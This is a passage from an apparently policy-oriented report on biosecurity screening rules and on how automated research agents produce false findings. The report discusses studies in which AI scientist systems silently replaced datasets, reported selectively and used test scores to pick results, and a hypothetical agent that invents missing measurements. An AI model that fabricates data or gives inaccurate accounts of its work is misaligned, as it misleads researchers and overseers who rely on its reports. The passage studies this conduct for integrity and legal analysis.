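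The White House finally issued the new policy on November 5, 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- send every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
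- verify its customers
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep its records for at least eight years.

The policy comes fully into force in October 2027. It also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, and limited offline use will have to meet conditions verified by NIST.

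Screening works fairly well for the unread design, because software compares the sequence itself with known dangers, whether or not a human has read it. If the screener flags the design, D will ask U to explain the order, and the investigator will then have to look at it. But the comparison works best for designs that resemble known pathogens and toxins. Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies based on lists may quickly become obsolete as AI generates new sequences. If nothing in the unread design resembles a known danger, D can ship it without breaking any rule.

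It is also unclear whether the policy covers U's order if L buys the DNA. The policy applies to recipients of federal money and their subrecipients. Federal grant rules generally distinguish a subrecipient, which carries out part of the funded project, from a contractor, which sells the same service to many customers. L looks more like a contractor. U would still be wise to insist on a certified supplier, because an institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

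False statements about compliance can also bring penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The Act treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. So if U certified that its purchases followed the policy but had arranged the pipeline so that nobody would find out whether they did, it couldn't use that ignorance as a defense.

**The cloud laboratory.** In both the US and the EU, L appears to have no general duty to verify its customers. It must follow export controls and the rules on particular substances, but other checks on who a customer is and what the product is for are mostly voluntary. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say that existing policy doesn't address the dangers of combining capable models with laboratories that people can use remotely. L also has a commercial reason to ask few questions, because customers can go to a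 laboratory that asks fewer.

| Party | US rules as of December 2026 | Proposed EU Biotech Act |
|---|---|---|
| U, as buyer | Must use certified suppliers if it has federal life sciences funding, once the deadlines arrive | Would have to show who it is and why it needs a listed product |
| M | No general duty to screen orders or verify users | Not directly covered if it only supplies a model; the AI Act applies |
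| D | Must screen, verify, report and keep records, but only to sell to federally funded buyers | Would have to do so for all buyers |
| Maker of benchtop synthesizers | Must build in screening, on the same condition as D | Would have to verify buyers of listed equipment |
| L | No general duty to verify customers | Probably covered only if it supplies a listed product |

### Extending the duty to private buyers

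The US policy applies through federal funding, so a company that pays for its own research can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. California has gone a little further, and the Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* warns that additional requirements may apply to purchases by state universities there. Many suppliers abroad have no legal duty to screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

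Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on January 29, 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. It hasn't become law, and neither has H.R. 10197, a House bill on the same subject. Both face the same January deadline as the AI LEAD and RISE Acts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, wants the sponsors to combine them into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress.

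Unusually, much of the industry supports regulation. Companies that screen compete with companies that save money by not screening, and a law would remove that disadvantage. Another reason, according to Mehta and Hopkins, is that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, which gives them an advantage. They think clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services would reduce that advantage.

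The EU may adopt binding rules first. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) proposes a regulation, which would apply directly, whereas the product liability directive needs national laws to take effect. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, sellers of listed "biotechnology products of concern" would have to verify each customer's identity and affiliation, assess whether the customer has a "legitimate need", and record every transaction. They would also have to refuse and report suspicious transactions. Penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue.

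Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the regulation in 2027. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported an agreement in June on an accompanying directive, but the screening duties are in the regulation.

It isn't clear how D would assess whether U has a legitimate need for a design nobody has read. U has a legitimate need for an enzyme, but nobody can explain why it needs this particular sequence. If D accepts the project's general purpose as a reason, asking about need will do little to catch accidents. If D demands a reason for each of several hundred sequences, someone at U will have to write them all, and will probably use M's model to do it.

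Supporters of mandatory screening also cite its economic benefits. In *Closing the implementation gap*, Peresson and Stadler (2026) cite a RAND Europe estimate that an EU-wide requirement would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures, and avoid about €6 of losses for each euro spent. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of a catastrophe, which nobody knows precisely. Peresson and Stadler also want benchtop machines to log who requests what and when, which would help in the case of the stolen password.

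### Research that the US government won't fund

On July 28, 2026, the White House released a separate policy on dangerous biological research. It restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" research and "international research of concern" (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The first term broadly means research that makes a disease agent or toxin more dangerous. Earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, but this one is based on the potential consequences of the research. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and, according to NIH's *White House Releases New U.S. Government Policy* (2026), adds review and reporting requirements for all life sciences research.

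The executive order that called for this policy defined dangerous research as work that could have serious consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" certain harmful outcomes. The word "achieve" can cover a harmful result that an automated pipeline produces without anyone wanting it. However, a funding ban works best before a project starts, when reviewers can read only the investigator's proposal, and a proposal to find an enzyme for a coating would look harmless.

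The policy treats design work done on a computer differently. It sets up a group of government agencies to monitor AI and computer-only research but doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). No one has to report the unread design as long as it stays in M's output.

### Select agents and the Responsible Official

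*Select agents* are several dozen pathogens and toxins that the US government considers especially dangerous. The health and agriculture departments jointly run the programme that controls them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Unlike the screening policy, the programme applies to private laboratories as well as federally funded ones. A laboratory must register before it holds a select agent, and must report any theft, loss or release. Anyone who will have access must first undergo an FBI check and get government approval.

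Each registered laboratory must name a *Responsible Official*, who has the authority to act for the laboratory and must ensure that it follows the rules. This person must be physically present at the site and able to respond to incidents, so a supervisor who watches by video isn't enough. This requirement is much stricter than the rule for new chemicals, which lets the qualified supervisor work from elsewhere. It is close to what Thompson wanted from an overseer, although the official usually works for the laboratory and so isn't very independent.

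Naming an official doesn't excuse the institution. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent, and the university failed to report it. The government suspended the university's select-agent research in 2007, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

Remote work makes it harder to tell who has access to an agent. Under the regulations, people have access if they possess the agent or could gain possession of it, and possession includes being able to carry, use or manipulate it. An investigator at U who tells L's robot arm to move a vial is arguably manipulating the contents from another city, so on a cautious reading the investigator needs approval too. But an FBI check on M's model would make little sense, so L would have to decide which approved person answers for the model's instructions.

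The rules work badly for the unread design. They don't cover a new toxin, because it isn't on the list. Even if the toxin is listed, L may never have registered, because it had no plans to work with select agents, and so would have no Responsible Official when the robots make the toxin. The rules also exempt small amounts of listed toxins. Above those amounts, L could face a civil penalty even though it didn't know what it had made. The statutory maximum is $500,000 for an organisation and $250,000 for an individual, before adjustments for inflation. Criminal liability for unregistered possession requires knowledge, so it could begin when somebody at L identifies the toxin and keeps it.

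Congress could use the select-agent laws to close part of the gap. In *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) suggests clearer authority under those laws, or a similar authority, to regulate DNA synthesis and benchtop machines. The duty to check would then begin when an order is placed, before L had anything to register.

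### Chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, almost every country has promised never to make or use chemical weapons. Each must also pass criminal laws that apply to people and companies on its territory and to its own citizens abroad. L and the investigator therefore answer to national courts, while the US answers to the other members for having such laws and enforcing them. An accident at a private laboratory wouldn't by itself put the US in breach.

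Under the treaty, any toxic chemical can be a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Compound 212 can permanently harm people, so it might well count as a toxic chemical. Use in a coating is a permitted purpose, but the same powder could be a chemical weapon if someone made it to injure people.

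National courts may read these laws more narrowly than the treaty's wording suggests. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Carol Anne Bond had spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the US law that implements the convention, but the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it didn't think Congress had meant the law to cover such a local crime.

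The treaty also lists especially dangerous chemicals, and governments must monitor their production above certain amounts. Some entries describe whole families of compounds, so a compound can be listed before anyone has made it. But the lists can lag behind events. Members first expanded them in 2019, the year after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England.

Suppose M's model proposes a compound from one of the listed families as a coating ingredient, and L's robots make it overnight. No general US rule appears to require anyone to screen orders for small molecules the way D screens DNA. L could use software to compare each structure with the treaty's lists. This would take little effort and would catch this compound, but it would miss a new poison outside the listed families.

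The US criminal law applies only to people who act *knowingly*, so probably nobody committed a crime that night. In the morning, a chemist at L recognises the structure. From then on, L knows what it has, and keeping the compound without a permitted purpose would be risky. If nobody reads the structure, L may never learn what it has, and the vial could stay in its freezer under a sample number.

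## How automated research systems produce false findings

In Case B, the coating is harmless but the paper about it is wrong, so chemical and biological safety rules don't help. The analysis agent filled in six wear readings that L's instrument never took. Real systems have done similar things, and they also reach false conclusions from genuine data.

### Invention, selection, leakage, measurement and interpretation

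*Invented data* are values that nobody measured. They can get into a paper without any intent to deceive. Programmers often test code on placeholder numbers and forget to replace them, and an agent can do the same. In Case B, an instruction to return a complete table might have been enough to lead to invented data.

Even cautiously invented data can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose the agent had set all six missing readings to the average of the 34 real ones. The average wouldn't change, but its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, would shrink by about 15%.

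*Selective reporting* means running many experiments or analyses and publishing only the best results. Suppose a pipeline compares 20 new coatings with the old one, and none is better. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Much optimisation software keeps the top result and discards the rest, so a pipeline can report selectively without anyone deciding to hide results.

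*Leakage* occurs when information from the data that researchers set aside to test a predictive model reaches the model during training. The test score then means little. Software can cause leakage by accident when it splits measurements at random and puts readings from the same batch of coating in both the training and test sets.

An *unsuitable measure* produces data on a different question from the one in the paper. A wear test of 100 strokes saves robot time, but a coating can survive 100 strokes and fail at 10,000.

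The last kind is *honest misinterpretation*, in which the data are real and fully reported but don't support the conclusion.

### What two AI scientists did

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for several of these faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. The systems had to work out a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. Luo and colleagues invented this task so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers, and designed a separate experiment for each fault.

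To detect leakage, researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers. They ran each system 20 times and found no case of leakage.

They did find something closer to Case B. Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data in one run and generated its own dataset in another. The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the data in five runs and reported a score of 100% in three of them. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers disclosed the change, and some of The AI Scientist v2's didn't either. The problem occurred in seven of 40 runs, which is too few for a precise rate but enough to show that it wasn't a one-off.

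The strongest evidence is about selective reporting. Both systems produce several versions of a project and choose among them by automatic scoring. Luo and colleagues assembled sets of five versions, ranked from best to worst, then reversed only their test scores. The reversal shouldn't affect the choice, because researchers are supposed to look at test scores only after choosing.

| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
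|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Each column covers 200 trials. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst version about half the time when that version had the best test score, and never otherwise. This happened because the scoring step had access to the test results. Hiding them until the end would remove this particular problem. The experiment doesn't measure how many finished papers would be wrong.

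Two automated research systems chose which accuracy measures to report arbitrarily, but they didn't appear to cherry-pick. Luo and colleagues offered them two equally valid measures, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours, and then mislabelled some test data so that one measure came out lower. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of its 40 runs and used its own measures instead.

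The systems also had to choose four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names and were listed in random order. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly, but when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, the share from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%. A reader of the resulting paper would see only that the method did well on four datasets.

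### Whether newer systems do better

Shah presented the findings of the same study in May 2026 at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver. According to the summary in Library Learning Space (2026), the systems made up data and used "p-hacking", which here means running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome.

NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, but the paper it covers doesn't establish that link. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs for the synthetic dataset was faster training or prototyping, and Luo and colleagues suggest that The AI Scientist v2 favoured shortcuts that scored well. The reason could matter to anyone deciding whether this was misconduct.

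According to NDTV, Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, thinks the findings deserve to be taken seriously and notes that such systems come with warnings about human oversight. Jeff Clune, replying for The AI Scientist, says its developers don't advocate publishing its output as is. That is fair, but the investigator in Case B read the draft and noticed nothing wrong.

The models in the study are now old (one was OpenAI's o3-mini), and nobody appears to have repeated the tests on current ones. The best evidence about newer systems comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. The researchers who wrote the two papers then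 reviewed what the agents wrote.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented data. If anything, the agents were quick to give up attractive claims. One ran a comparison that overturned its own headline result. The other found apparent evidence against its conclusion, then checked the statistics and discovered an error.

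The agents rejected their first ideas after testing them on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic, then presented weak negative results as substantive findings. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". In the coating pipeline, this would be like trying six additives and announcing that additives don't work. Nobody would get a bad coating, but other laboratories might abandon a good idea.

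An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper had warned the agent that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish such a general conclusion. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision across the two projects. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and their final reports cited a more lenient reviewing tool that had rated early drafts favorably. A paper can therefore be released with its main fault intact even when the log contains a correct diagnosis of it.

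(The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and the study covered only two questions. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of them had nearly all the same problems.)

The study gives some reason to hope that newer agents invent data less often, but it doesn't show that their conclusions are reliable. An investigator who checks only that every number is real would miss most of the problems in the two papers.

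### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab at Berkeley is a more complicated case because it made real powders and took real measurements. In 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

The A-Lab's software chose the recipes and analyzed the X-ray scans of the products. Each crystalline compound scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern of peaks. The software estimated which compounds were present and then adjusted a calculated pattern to match the measured one, a technique called Rietveld refinement. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab counted the synthesis as a success.

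Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on social media soon after publication. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others then did a full reanalysis. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined all 43 claimed products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new.

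The most common problem was disorder, in which similar metals, such as magnesium and nickel, share the same positions in a crystal at random. The A-Lab's targets came from a database that gives each metal its own fixed positions. Real crystals are often disordered, and chemists had already reported disordered versions of many of the targets. The X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions may differ by one small peak or hardly at all. In one magnesium-nickel oxide, the peaks that would have revealed the predicted order were missing, and the pattern matched a mixture that chemists had studied for years. Five other products were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

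Leeman and colleagues counted the errors in the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as full successes. Some products had several.

| Error | Products affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, though a disordered version was known | 24 |
| Calculated pattern fits the measurements very badly | 18 |
| Structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

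Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab team, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted further data to support the results. He accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The *Author Correction* (2026), published more than two years after the paper, explains that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Szymanski and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. Szymanski's team dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. This was a form of leakage, since a compound in the training data is a poor test of whether the software can make unfamiliar ones.

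The corrected paper has "inorganic materials" in its title instead of "novel materials", and reports 36 successes out of 57. (A summary line in the PubMed Central copy still credits the laboratory with 41 novel compounds.)

The correction counts a target as made if either an ordered or a partly disordered version formed, so by that standard the A-Lab can succeed by making something chemists already knew. The two groups still disagree about the evidence. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that in all 36 cases a satisfactory fit requires the target compound, whereas Leeman and colleagues think known materials could explain most of the patterns.

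Some of the errors came from the automated analysis. The software accepted fits that missed strong peaks, and it often failed to identify what else was in the powder. Palgrave compared its work to that of a "completely novice human". The calculations behind the database also can't easily represent two metals sharing a position, so the software started with the wrong list of possibilities.

People were responsible for the rest. They chose the word "novel" and set the threshold for success at half the sample, which Leeman and colleagues consider unusually low for this kind of chemistry. When they suspected that disorder explained a poor fit, they substituted a disordered structure, and they should then have asked whether that version was already known. A better X-ray program would have reduced the number of errors, but it wouldn't have corrected the word "novel" in the title.

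### How one model can spoil many papers

A popular model that misreads X-ray patterns can affect every group that uses it, whereas a chemist with the same weakness affects a few papers. Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, found that agents could produce a plausible new paper in about 30 minutes with no human checkpoints, so the number of papers could grow quickly.

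Some papers already show signs of errors with a common origin. R&D World reports that James Heathers, who investigates errors in medical research, found the same few mistakes in about 200 papers on Google Scholar. One was "Kolmogorovor", a misspelling of the mathematician Kolmogorov's name. Heathers thinks the repetition is improbable unless the papers share a source. The same wrong assumption in 200 data analyses would be much harder to find than a misspelling, which is easy to search for.

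Shared errors also make agreement between groups less convincing. Suppose an analyst has a 10% chance of misreading a certain kind of result. If two groups use independent analysts, the chance that both misread it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both groups use the same model, and it always makes the same mistake on the same kind of data, the chance stays at 10%. The second group's agreement then adds no evidence, although readers will think it confirms the finding.

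Switching to another company's model may help less than one would hope. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, and the answers were similar in meaning. This is only indirect evidence, because proposing a hypothesis is different from analysing data. But Bisht and colleagues also argue that published papers seldom describe failed experiments or the quirks that make a measurement misleading, so models trained on them are likely to share the same blind spots. A model can also pass a bias on to another model that learns from its output, even if the bias isn't visible in any single example.

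### What would catch the errors

Reading only the paper is a poor way to find these faults. Luo and colleagues tested this with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in place of human reviewers. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when also given the execution logs and code. The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand, including the leakage, and those may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

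A model with 74% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the papers it flags. Even with the logs, this one found 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If a journal received 1,000 papers and 100 had one of these faults, the model would flag 78 of those and 270 sound papers, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. An editor could use it to choose which papers to examine but shouldn't rely on it to reject them.

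Repeating the experiment catches different things:

| Fault | Repeating the experiment | Reviewing the logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data | Catches it if the inventions changed the result | Shows values with no matching measurement |
| Selective reporting | Usually catches it, because a lucky result seldom recurs | Shows the runs that the paper left out |
| Leakage | Catches it if the new test data are really separate | Shows where training and test data overlap |
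| Unsuitable measure | Misses it if the second group uses the same measure | Shows who or what chose the measure, but not whether it suits the question |
| Honest misinterpretation | Misses it if the second group uses the same analysis | May miss it if the reviewer shares the mistaken assumption |

In Case B, reviewing the logs takes far less effort than repeating the work. L's instrument files contain 34 readings and the draft reports 40, so a short program could find the discrepancy before the investigator submitted the paper. Another group might take a year to try to replicate the result, and if they failed, they still wouldn't know whether the first group had invented data, been lucky or used a slightly different recipe.

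Repeating the A-Lab's experiments or reading complete logs of its work would not have been enough to expose its errors. Another robotic laboratory that made the same powders and ran the same software would probably have announced the same compounds, and the logs would have shown the software working as its developers intended. Chemists with different assumptions found the errors by checking whether a known material would explain the X-ray patterns just as well. They didn't have to make any powder, but they had to reconstruct the measurements from the published graphs, which gave them poorer data than the originals.

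## Research misconduct rules and the duties of authors

In Case B, U can discover within minutes that six of the 40 wear readings don't exist. Deciding whether the investigator committed misconduct takes much longer, because it depends on what the investigator knew before publishing.

The main US rules are in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and known as Part 93 after their place in the federal regulations. The current version applies to allegations that an institution receives on or after 1 January 2026. It covers only biomedical and behavioural research that the Public Health Service supports, largely through the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Research on an ordinary protective coating falls outside it, so this section assumes that the NIH funds the project because the coating might also protect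 hip implants.

### Reporting data that somebody else made up

Part 93 defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". The agent made up the six readings, but U can bring a case only against a *respondent*, which Part 93 defines as an individual, so U cannot bring one against M or M's model.

The investigator can argue that someone who only reported the numbers didn't make them up. An administrative judge rejected a similar defence from Frank Sauer, a researcher who blamed saboteurs for false images in his papers and grant applications. According to *Defining “recklessness” in research misconduct proceedings* (2023), the judge held that the definitions cover people who report results somebody else created. By reporting the data, Sauer had adopted "its flaws, as his own". The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Recommended Decision Granting Summary Judgment*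 (2017) went against him because the essential facts were undisputed.

An agent that invents data without telling anyone resembles a saboteur, so the investigator would probably lose this argument too. U could also allege falsification because the paper left out the instrument fault. Falsification includes omitting data or results so that the research record is inaccurate.

A finding of misconduct has three further requirements. The investigator's conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the research community. The investigator must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. U must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not.

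### What counts as reckless

Under Part 93, people act intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, and knowingly if they are aware of it. The investigator meant to publish a paper but didn't know it contained invented readings, so neither definition applies. That leaves recklessness, which the 2005 version of Part 93 didn't define. HHS now defines it as proposing, performing or reviewing research, or reporting results, "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

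The word "known" was already in dispute in *ORI v. Kreipke*, a 2018 decision published by HHS. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which handles misconduct cases for the department, argued that researchers are reckless if they knew *or should have known* of an increased risk that their material was false. The judge instead defined recklessness as acting without proper caution despite a known risk.

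Christian Kreipke studied brain injuries at Wayne State University in Detroit. ORI accused him of using falsely labelled images and graphs 64 times in grant applications, papers, posters and a book. It couldn't prove that he had mislabelled any of them himself, because everyone in the laboratory had access to the computers. The judge decided that ORI didn't need to prove this, and found 23 instances of reckless misconduct.

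The finding rested largely on the fact that Kreipke knew, when he took over his laboratory in 2009, that it was disorganised and kept poor records. *Defining “recklessness”* quotes the judge's conclusion that it was therefore reckless "to simply assume" that the material in his grants, articles and posters was reliable. The judge held more broadly that including data without validating it shows a lack of proper care and indifference to the risk.

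Kreipke's five-year exclusion from federal contracts and grants began on 13 July 2018, according to the Office of Research Integrity (2018). ORI had wanted ten years. HCCA's *Citing Process Issues, Researcher in Precedent-Setting ‘Reckless’ Case Appeals Debarment* reports that he appealed, arguing that the penalty was excessive and that he had been denied a chance to contest it. In the same issue of the HCCA newsletter, a former ORI deputy called the ruling "disappointing" and "troubling".

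An agent that can fill in a results table unsupervised is a bit like a laboratory where anyone can edit the images. The comparison is imperfect because Kreipke had plenty of warning about his laboratory, and 23 false reports are harder to excuse than one.

The case also shows how an inquiry can settle on one person too early. Kreipke's former supervisor, Jose Rafols, had been responsible for the laboratory and was the principal investigator or first author on some of the disputed documents. He declined five interview requests, and Wayne State never investigated him. The judge found the explanation for this "neither reasonable nor credible". U could make the same mistake in Case B if it looked only at the investigator and did not ask whether someone at the integrator had told the agent to always return a complete table.

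### Three versions of Case B

If the agent had invented a reading in an earlier run, and the investigator had complained to M about it by email, then publishing the next draft without opening L's files would clearly be reckless, because the investigator would have known about the risk and done nothing.

If the investigator had never had a warning, the failure looks like negligence, which isn't enough for a misconduct finding under Part 93. But the boundary between negligence and recklessness is unclear. Several commenters on the draft rules asked for examples to distinguish careless supervision from reckless supervision. HHS reworded its definition of "recklessly" in response, but the final rule contains no examples.

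It is also hard to believe that someone who runs an AI pipeline in 2026 has never heard of models inventing data. Luo and colleagues documented research agents replacing datasets, and the press covered their study. It makes more sense to read "a known risk" as one the investigator personally knew about, because nobody can be indifferent to a risk they have never heard of. The phrase could also mean a risk that the field knows about, as when doctors speak of the known risks of an operation. On that reading, published studies could settle whether the risk was known.

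Published evidence would still help U prove this. If the investigator had cited one of the studies, reviewed a paper on the subject or received M's written warning, a committee could reasonably conclude that he or she probably knew.

It is harder to say how specific an author's knowledge must be for a finding of recklessness. Almost everyone knows that language models make mistakes, but fewer people know that an agent may fill gaps in a table of measurements. Kreipke was reckless without knowing that any particular image was false, because he knew about conditions that made false images more likely. By analogy, it may be enough to know that the agent can write values into the results table and that nothing compares them with L's files. A vague sense that AI is unreliable shouldn't be enough, because then an author would be reckless for missing almost any invented number.

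Requiring personal knowledge rewards ignorance, because an investigator who avoids reading about AI failures is safer than one who keeps up with them. In *Kreipke*, ORI wanted "knowingly" to cover deliberate ignorance, but the judge declined, and the 2024 definitions don't mention it. U can largely solve this by sending everyone who uses the pipeline a one-page warning about invented data, since nobody who has read it can plausibly deny knowing of the risk.

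Finally, suppose the investigator did check, but in a way that couldn't have exposed the fabrication, such as recalculating the average from the 40 readings in the draft. The result would match because the agent correctly averaged the readings it had made up. Asking M's model whether the data are genuine is not much better.

*Defining “recklessness” in research misconduct proceedings* proposes that committees ask whether the respondent included false data without verifying it, and whether the respondent took "appropriate and sufficient action" to protect the integrity of the data. (The article requires a yes to both for a finding of misconduct, but it presumably means a no to the second, since a yes would favour the respondent.) Recalculating the average was not sufficient, so the investigator could fail this test. But the article predates the 2024 definition, which depends on indifference,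 and someone who sincerely tried to check wasn't indifferent. It would be different if the investigator knew that the check was worthless and did it for show.

These answers depend on who funded the work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which is more likely to fund work on a coating, recognises the same three states of mind. However, *Defining “recklessness”* quotes guidance from the NSF's inspector general that people can be reckless if they took a risk without thinking, even if they "did not fully realize the risk". The investigator who had no warning would be more likely to be found reckless under that guidance.

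### How U must investigate

U can't ignore a credible allegation. It first assesses whether the allegation falls under Part 93. If it does, U has 90 days for a preliminary inquiry and, if the allegation may have substance, 180 days for a full investigation. U can extend the inquiry if it records why, but it needs ORI's permission to extend the investigation.

U must also secure the evidence promptly, if possible before or when it tells the investigator about the allegation. This is difficult when L holds the instrument files and M holds the agent's logs. Under Part 93, an institution's members include people who work for its contractors, and U must take all reasonable and practical steps to get its members to cooperate and hand over records. L's staff would probably qualify as members. But U may have no power to compel them, and Wayne State couldn't make even its own professor give an interview.

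The investigator will probably plead honest error, which isn't misconduct. HHS proposed a definition of "honest error" but dropped it after commenters objected that it was unnecessary. The investigator must prove this defence, but the committee must also consider any credible evidence of honest error when deciding whether U has proved recklessness. An email in which the investigator asked a student to check the numbers could therefore help even if it didn't prove the defence.

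Missing records now count against researchers less often. Under the 2005 rules, a lack of records could itself be evidence of misconduct if the researcher had recklessly failed to keep them and that failure departed significantly from accepted practice. The 2024 rules specify two narrower situations: the researcher destroyed records after learning of the allegations, or claimed to have records but refused to provide them. HHS says committees may still draw adverse conclusions from other facts. If L deleted its instrument files after 30 days and the investigator had never asked for a copy, the missing files would have counted more heavily against the investigator under the 2005 rules.

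If the committee recommends a finding of misconduct, its report must identify the individual who committed it, so it can't attribute the misconduct to the pipeline alone. If it recommends no finding, it must explain why in detail. HHS estimates that the paperwork under the new rules takes institutions about 961 hours per case, which costs roughly $106,000 at the wage rate it uses.

U can also apply its own standards of conduct, whatever ORI decides. It could discipline the investigator for carelessness without calling it research misconduct.

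### Europe and Denmark

The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which the federation of European academies (ALLEA) revised in 2023, also defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. It largely leaves the question of the researcher's state of mind to national and institutional rules, but it lists hiding the use of AI as an unacceptable practice. An investigator in Europe who concealed the agent's role could therefore breach the code even if every reading were real.

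Universities that accept money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, agree by contract to follow the code's principles, even though the code isn't a law. The EU can reduce a grant if a university breaks that agreement, so U could lose money even if no national body punished the investigator.

Denmark's 2017 law on research misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed intentionally or through gross negligence. A national committee decides cases. Gross negligence generally depends on how far someone fell below the care expected of them, so it doesn't necessarily require that they knew of the risk. Published studies of fabrication therefore help to prove what a careful investigator should have known, whereas in the US they help to prove what the investigator did know.

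| What happened before publication | Part 93 | NSF guidance | Danish law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investigator knew that the agent invents data and didn't check | Reckless | Reckless | Very likely gross negligence |
| The investigator had no warning and didn't check | Probably not misconduct | Possibly reckless | Depends on how obvious the risk was |
| The investigator sincerely ran a useless check | Probably not misconduct | Probably not, unless the check was thoughtless | Depends on how poor the check was |

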